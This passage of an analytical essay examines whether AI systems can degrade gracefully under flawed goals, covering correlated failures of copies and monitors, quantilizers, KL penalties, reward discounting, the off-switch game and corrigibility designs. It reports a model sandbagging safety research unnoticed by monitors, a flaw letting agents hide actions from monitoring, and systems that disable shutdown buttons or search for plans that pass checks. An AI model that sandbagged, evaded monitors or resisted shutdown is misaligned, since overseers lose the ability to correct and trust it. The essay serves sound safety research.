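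Outside reviewers could not confirm all the repairs either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

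Competition limits how long developers are willing to wait. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90. He said publicly that a complete stop to AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. A week earlier, Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), Axios reported that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control in internal tests, and that the companies were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratory. Neither company had announced a general halt.

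These reports come from the companies and their employees, so outsiders cannot tell how much harder control has become. They fit the premise better than they fit the idea of routine maintenance, but they also show that developers noticed the difficulty while they could still respond to it.

### Copies and monitors may share the error

A waterworks with five pumps can keep running when one pump's shaft cracks, because the other four don't share the fault. Copies of an AI model share everything in its training, including any error in the goal, so extra copies don't protect against that error. In an experiment by Hägele and colleagues, averaging 32 answers from one model removed nearly all the variance but left the bias unchanged.

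Using different models helps only as far as their errors differ. Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Hägele and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that models' errors become more alike as they grow larger and more capable. If so, redundancy among leading models may become less effective as developers come to depend on it.

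A monitor can also depend on the system it watches. OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag Astra's underperformance on safety research, and in most of those sessions Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. This can happen even if the monitor and the model share no goal error, because a monitor that relies on a model's account of its own work has little evidence of a problem that the account omits.

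The objection is that checks built in different ways need not fail together, and the same episode supports it. Researchers exposed Astra's underperformance with matched tasks and a hidden list of requirements, which did not depend on the model's account of itself. METR and Redwood, both outside the company, found the weakness that could have hidden agents' actions. Hidden software tests, network logs and human inspection draw on different information, so one misleading report is less likely to defeat them all.

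Building checks differently does not help if they all apply the same wrong standard, as when two monitors both judge the maintenance system by the number of open fault reports. A person who measures the flow in the pipes is a better check, because flow is what the town wants from the waterworks.

Independent checks also protect less well against a system that searches for plans that get past them than against harmful plans that arise by chance. If two independent checks each miss one harmful plan in ten, together they miss one in a hundred, which is a good result when harmful plans are rare and random. But if a system can try 100 harmful plans, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets past both checks. This assumes that the system can find that plan without setting off an alarm. A check that stops the system at its first failed attempt would do much better.

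OpenAI uses AI agents to test its own barriers. If these testers resemble the models in training, they may overlook the same escape routes. That shared blind spot does no harm while neither can find those routes, but a stronger model might find them. The premise is therefore right about copies but unproven for monitors in general. Developers have to establish a monitor's independence for each model it monitors, and again whenever that model changes.

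### Impossible, or not yet shown?

The five premises don't prove that AI systems can never degrade gracefully, because none of them holds for every system at every level of capability. Even under unlimited optimization, a proxy with slightly wrong weights may produce only slightly worse results than a perfect one. A filter with a 1 percent error rate works well for a system that has only one harmful option. Some capable models fail erratically, and averaging their answers helps. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra before release, and its researchers found a failure that the monitors had missed.

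The premises do support the weaker conclusion that developers must design for graceful degradation and show that they have achieved it over a stated range of capability. This conclusion requires only that each condition for graceful degradation can fail in AI systems, and that success with one model does not guarantee success with the next. For example, Astra underperformed on safety research, although the previous model had not.

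Such a range has to cover how the model is deployed as well as the model itself. The operators of the waterworks might claim that a mistake in the fault count will deprive the town of at most 2 percent of its water, provided that they run only one copy of the system, it compares no more than 1,000 plans, and it has no access to the reporting software. The claim would no longer apply if they connected the software or ran a thousand copies. Engineers on Ariane 5 went outside such a range when they relied on a limit that held for Ariane 4's trajectory but not for the new rocket's.

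The upper limit of the safe range is harder to state for an AI system than a weight limit is for a bridge. A truck weighs the same whether or not its driver knows about the scale, but a model's measured capability can depend on how it behaves during the test. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from below 20 hours to above it, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. A developer who had promised safe behavior up to 20 hours could not have said whether the model was within that limit.

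Carlsmith's position is compatible with the weaker conclusion. He wants a system to behave corrigibly at a particular level of capability, in a particular environment and on particular tasks, rather than on every conceivable input. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any such range will extend to superintelligence. They expect a much more capable system to constantly meet situations radically unlike its training because it has more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to raise a system's capability while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. Whether they can do this depends largely on how well the tests work on a system that may recognize them.

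## Designs meant to keep harm in proportion to the error

A design that degrades gracefully must limit the harm from a wrong goal even when the system pursues that goal well. Some proposals limit how hard the system optimizes, some make it cautious where its reward is uncertain, and some make it accept correction. All of them make the system somewhat less useful, and all rely on something that designers can also get wrong.

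### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a kind of agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would carry out the most profitable plan it could find, whereas a quantilizer picks at random from a set of good plans.

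A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability $\gamma(a)$ that some trusted source, such as a careful human trader, would take action $a$. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score and keeps the top ones, up to a total base probability of $q$. It then picks one of those at random, with chances proportional to their base probabilities. With $q = 0.01$, it samples from the highest-scoring 1 percent of the trader's actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one.

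The kept actions have a total base probability of $q$, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by $q$ to make them add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm from an action and $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}{q}$$

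If the trader's actions have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. This limit doesn't depend on how the proxy ranks the actions, so it holds however wrong the proxy is and however well the system understands the market.

This protection lowers the quantilizer's average proxy score, which the next table gives in standard deviations above the base average. The table assumes that proxy scores under the base distribution are normal.

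| Fraction $q$ | Average proxy score | Highest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.9 | no limit |

*Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, notes that users can choose the fraction $q$ to suit their tolerance for risk. But each tenfold cut in $q$ multiplies the permitted harm by ten and adds less to the score than the previous cut.

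The inequality also limits the chance of good results. If a researcher has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a certain cure, a quantilizer that imitates her with $q = 0.01$ has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. A reply in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* raises this objection, arguing that people want AI to do unlikely things, so they can't also restrict it to likely ones.

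The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If the trader causes a crash one time in 100, the guarantee for $q = 0.01$ allows a crash probability of 1, so it offers no protection. Designers would also have to know the base rate of harm, and showing with 95 percent confidence that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million harmless actions. A base that makes every option equally likely doesn't require a trusted person, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that, for most utility functions, a quantilizer with such a base tends to favor the larger of two suitably related sets of options. If gaining power opens up more options, the quantilizer will tend to gain power.

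The guarantee can fail over repeated choices even when the base is safe. Suppose a careful engineer at the waterworks closes one fault report in 100 unread. The maintenance system imitates her with $q = 0.01$, choosing afresh for each report. Closing a report unread always gets the highest score, so it makes up the whole top 1 percent, and the system closes every report unread. If the engineer's choices were independent, she would close ten in a row unread with probability $10^{-20}$. Each of the system's choices can be at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base, but a sequence of ten can be up to $100^{10}$ times as likely.

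One remedy is to rank whole plans, so that the factor $1/q$ applies only once per plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this for Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential decisions. However, the system gains much less this way. Over 100 independent decisions with normally distributed scores, choosing from the top 1 percent each time raises the total score by an average of about 267 standard deviations of a single decision's score, while choosing from the top 1 percent of complete plans raises it by about 27.

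### KL penalties

Developers of language models often limit optimization with a KL penalty. During training, they reduce the proxy reward by $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so a change improves the result only if it raises the proxy reward by more than it raises the penalty.

A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, from its base, but a system held to 4.6 nats does not have the quantilizer's guarantee. KL divergence is an average over outputs, so it can permit a huge increase in a single rare one. If the original model does something harmful one time in a million, and the new one does it with probability $p$ but otherwise behaves the same way, the divergence is

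$$p \ln\frac{p}{10^{-6}} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-10^{-6}}$$

This reaches 4.6 nats at $p = 0.38$. A divergence limit of 4.6 nats can therefore allow a 38 percent chance of harm, while a quantilizer with the same divergence takes at most one harmful action in 10,000. Even a limit of 0.1 nats allows a 1.2 percent chance.

Those are worst cases, which arise when the proxy greatly overrates the harmful output. Developers can rule them out by clipping the proxy score to a range of fixed width $R$. The best policy under a KL penalty gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is its score, so no output can become more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as under $\pi_0$. If $R/\beta$ is 4.6, that factor is about 100, as for the quantilizer. The drawback is that an excellent answer and a very good one get the same score once both reach the top of the range.

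Trust Region Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method, keeps each new policy close to the previous one, as measured by KL divergence. This stabilizes training, but many small updates can still take a system far from where it started. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* notes that a system trained this way remains vulnerable to reward hacking if its objective is flawed.

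### Stopping before the true score falls

Developers can also stop training, or stop adding candidates, while the true score is still rising. On the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022, stopping too soon loses much less of the gain than going too far. Stopping at $k$ times the KL divergence at the peak keeps $2\sqrt{k} - k$ of the greatest possible gain, which is 75 percent at a quarter of the peak divergence and zero at four times the peak divergence.

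To use this, the developer needs some idea of where the peak is. Neither Aouad and colleagues' scaling law nor Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks result provides that for a real system.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from this ignorance that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. They observe that training does not produce a model that fully satisfies its objective, even if the objective is right, because a finite network cannot represent every function, its training data cover only a sample of situations, and training stops before it finds the best solution. These errors add to the gap that misspecification creates between the training objective and the designers' intentions.

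Further optimization tends to turn harmful as the tail of that discrepancy gets heavier relative to the tail of the true value, according to theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka that Maier and colleagues rely on. Nobody can check how the tails compare in a real system, because nobody can write down the true objective. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default", since the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They add that capable agents would tend to preserve themselves and resist control, so a loss could be irreversible. Developers should therefore stop optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so that it cannot optimize further.

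The inference to a "plausible default" is weak because the theorems cover particular families of distributions, and having many ways to be wrong does not imply heavy tails. The sum of many small, independent errors has a close to normal distribution, and Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested.

A larger difficulty is that developers need a limit because they don't know where the true score peaks, but they can't set one properly without knowing that. A developer who doesn't know whether the peak is at 4 nats or 400 cannot tell whether stopping at 10 leaves a margin. Maier and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the limit and no estimate of the usefulness lost. Their argument does support stopping sooner than one otherwise would, if going too far is much worse than stopping short.

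A limit on training also doesn't restrict the optimization that operators add later by comparing more of the model's outputs or running more copies. Stopping training early increases one of the errors that the argument starts from, the distance between the trained model and the best solution. If the objective includes obeying safety instructions, a model whose training was stopped early may obey them less reliably.

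### Discounting uncertain rewards

A uniform limit on optimization restricts a system even on plans whose value its designers understand well, whereas pessimistic reward estimates restrict it mainly where its information is poor.

Let $V(a)$ be the true value of an action and $L(a)$ an estimate that is never higher than $V(a)$. If the system takes the action $\hat a$ with the highest $L$, and $a_0$ is a familiar, safe action, then

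$$V(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a) \ge L(a_0)$$

If the pessimistic estimates are never too high, the result is at least as good as the estimate for the safe action, however many alternatives the system compares. Such estimates are hard to find. One action whose estimate is too high is enough to break the guarantee, and a wider search is more likely to find it.

Engineers often use an ensemble for this purpose. They train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. In this invented example, three models score two plans for the waterworks:

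| Plan | Three scores | Average | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the pumps | 7, 8, 7 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Close all reports unread | 14, 2, 11 | 9.0 | 2.8 |

A system that uses the average score closes the reports, while a pessimistic one repairs the pumps. But if all three models learned from people who judged the waterworks by its fault count, they might all give the second plan a 12. The standard deviation would then be zero, and the pessimistic system would close the reports too. Ensembles therefore have the same weakness as the programs Knight and Leveson tested, since a shared mistake produces no disagreement.

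UARD, a 2026 method for discounting rewards, trains several networks to estimate the long-run reward of each action and measures how much their estimates differ. It also measures how much human annotators disagree about the reward, and gives less weight to rewards where either kind of disagreement is large. Conservative Q-Learning, an earlier method, penalizes actions outside its training data more uniformly.

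The paper compares UARD with nine other methods on small grid worlds and two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. UARD reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent and stayed competitive when the reward was correct. With 10 to 30 percent noise in the annotations, UARD's safety violations stayed near zero, while the other methods' violations rose almost in proportion to the noise.

These results are encouraging for errors that produce disagreement, but the three annotators were simulated. Real people can agree on a mistake, for example by preferring the same confident but false answer. UARD excludes such shared mistakes by assuming that the expected error in a reward never exceeds some increasing function of the two uncertainties. The paper also proves that learning converges to a single solution, but that solution may be bad. The experiments don't show whether the 93.6 percent reduction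 would hold under a much stronger optimizer.

An uncertain system can also let a person decide. In the off-switch game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the robot off. Suppose an action is worth 10 points with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a person who judges correctly 90 percent of the time is worth 5 on average, so the robot waits.

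*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that five statistics determine what the robot will do, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's incentive to wait can disappear as it becomes more confident. If it puts the probability of a good result at 0.95, acting is worth 9 points and waiting is worth 8.5. If a more capable system draws confident conclusions from a mistaken model of what people want, it will stop asking when it needs correction.

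### Designs that accept correction

Corrigible designs are meant to keep a system open to correction even when it is confident. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which makes up the utility a system would lose by being shut down. If the waterworks system expects 100 points from continuing to run and none after shutdown, the designers give it 100 points when they shut it down. It then has nothing to gain by disabling the shutdown button or by getting someone to press it.

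An error in compensating a system for shutdown can become more dangerous as the system improves. If the system would score 100 points by continuing to run and the designers give it 99 for being shut down, shutdown lowers its score by 1 point. A weak version leaves the shutdown button alone if disabling it would lower its score by 5 points, but a stronger version that would lose only half a point disables it. Even exact compensation gives the system no reason to repair a broken button, since its expected score is the same whether or not the button works.

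Nayebi (2025) observes in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that utility indifference also fails to ensure that an agent is honest or that any systems it builds are corrigible. His design scores five things separately: waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding side effects that close off future options, and doing the task. The system maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a safety failure. For example, if task scores run from −1 to 1 and the smallest side-effect penalty is 0.001, side effects need more than 2,000 times the weight of the task.

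For a single decision, Nayebi gives a limit on the probability that the system acts without approval, lies or causes such a side effect:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the maximum error in the learned score, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the most the system can fall short of the best policy. The three $\Delta$ terms are safety margins that depend on the weights. If each margin is 10 and both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 1.5 percent. Doubling both errors doubles this limit to 3 percent, so the permitted harm grows in proportion to the error, as graceful degradation requires.

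But the theorem assumes that the learned score is nearly right in every possible history. The paper's abstract mentions mean-squared error, but a low mean-squared error is a much weaker requirement because it only limits an average. Suppose the score is off by 100 in one history in a million and exact in all the others. Its mean-squared error is only 0.01, but $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is 100, and the formula gives no protection.

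Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps, but under a condition that few practical systems would meet. It involves the discount factor $\gamma$, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Each margin must exceed

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest possible weighted task score. Given how the margins depend on the weights, the largest safety weight must then exceed $2\varepsilon_0$ and the other three must each exceed $\varepsilon_0$. Their sum is above $5\varepsilon_0$ but below $B_{\max}$, which is possible only if $\gamma$ is less than 1/11. Such a system would care less than a tenth as much about the next step as about the present one.

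The limit on failure also grows quickly with the number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the formula for five steps includes a factor of about 168,000, so the errors would have to be tiny for the guarantee to be useful.

The system is less useful under this design because it waits for approval whenever it can. If it proposes 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, one day's proposals take 83 hours to review. The design also depends on the reviewer's judgement. Nayebi proves that a corrigible system can still do net harm, and his proof of benefit for a single decision assumes that people switch the system off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown.

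Developers would also have to measure the five quantities. The longer version of the paper suggests, for example, checking truthfulness against retrieved documents and measuring side effects by changes inside the model. It reports that measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but would need richer data for agents that work for hours. The workshop version, published in February 2026, says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Each measure is a proxy, so a system could learn to pass the document check without being truthful.

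### When the definition of corrigibility is wrong

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks competing goals are the main threat to corrigibility. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. A system that also cared about curing diseases might resist shutdown to finish a cure, but one that cared only about being correctable would not have that reason to resist.

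According to the proposal, small errors should shrink because a mostly corrigible system would point out its own flaws and help its developers fix them, whereas a system with slightly wrong ethical values might defend those values. If this is right, greater capability could make the error easier to correct. The drawback is that such a system would also serve a malicious or foolish owner.

In an October 2025 interview, Harms told Wilbin that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, the researcher Jeremy Gillen doubted that an early attempt would make a superintelligent system behave better. Harms has also since become more pessimistic about gradual correction. Developers find flaws through visible signs, and training may remove the sign while leaving the flaw.

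Harms also found a serious error in a formula he had proposed for measuring how much power an AI leaves people. The formula subtracts one average from another, and both averages score outcomes by a randomly chosen set of values. In the first, a person's request expresses the values used for scoring, whatever her own values are. In the second, her request expresses her own values. He intended the subtraction to set a sensible zero point, but an AI can also raise the difference by lowering the second average.

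In a simplified example, each person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Getting the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the AI can also cause a disaster worth $-D$ to everyone. An obedient AI always serves the drink a person requests. A destructive AI causes the disaster whenever a person requests the drink they actually want, and otherwise obeys.

| Policy | First average | Second average | Score |
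|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Destructive, $D = 10$ | −4.5 | −10 | 5.5 |
| Destructive, $D = 1{,}000$ | −499.5 | −1,000 | 500.5 |

People's requests usually express their values, so the destructive AI would cause the disaster in ordinary use. A system too weak to cause a disaster, or unable to tell what people value, would serve drinks and look corrigible. The error in the formula stays the same, but the reward for exploiting it grows with the damage the AI can do.

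Harms has discarded the formula but still favors corrigibility as a target. His mistake shows that a goal meant to make other errors correctable can itself contain an error that grows with optimization power, though it doesn't show that every definition of corrigibility would fail this way. A quantilizer using the same formula would be safer than a maximizer, because its chance of choosing the destructive policy would be at most $1/q$ times the chance under its base distribution.
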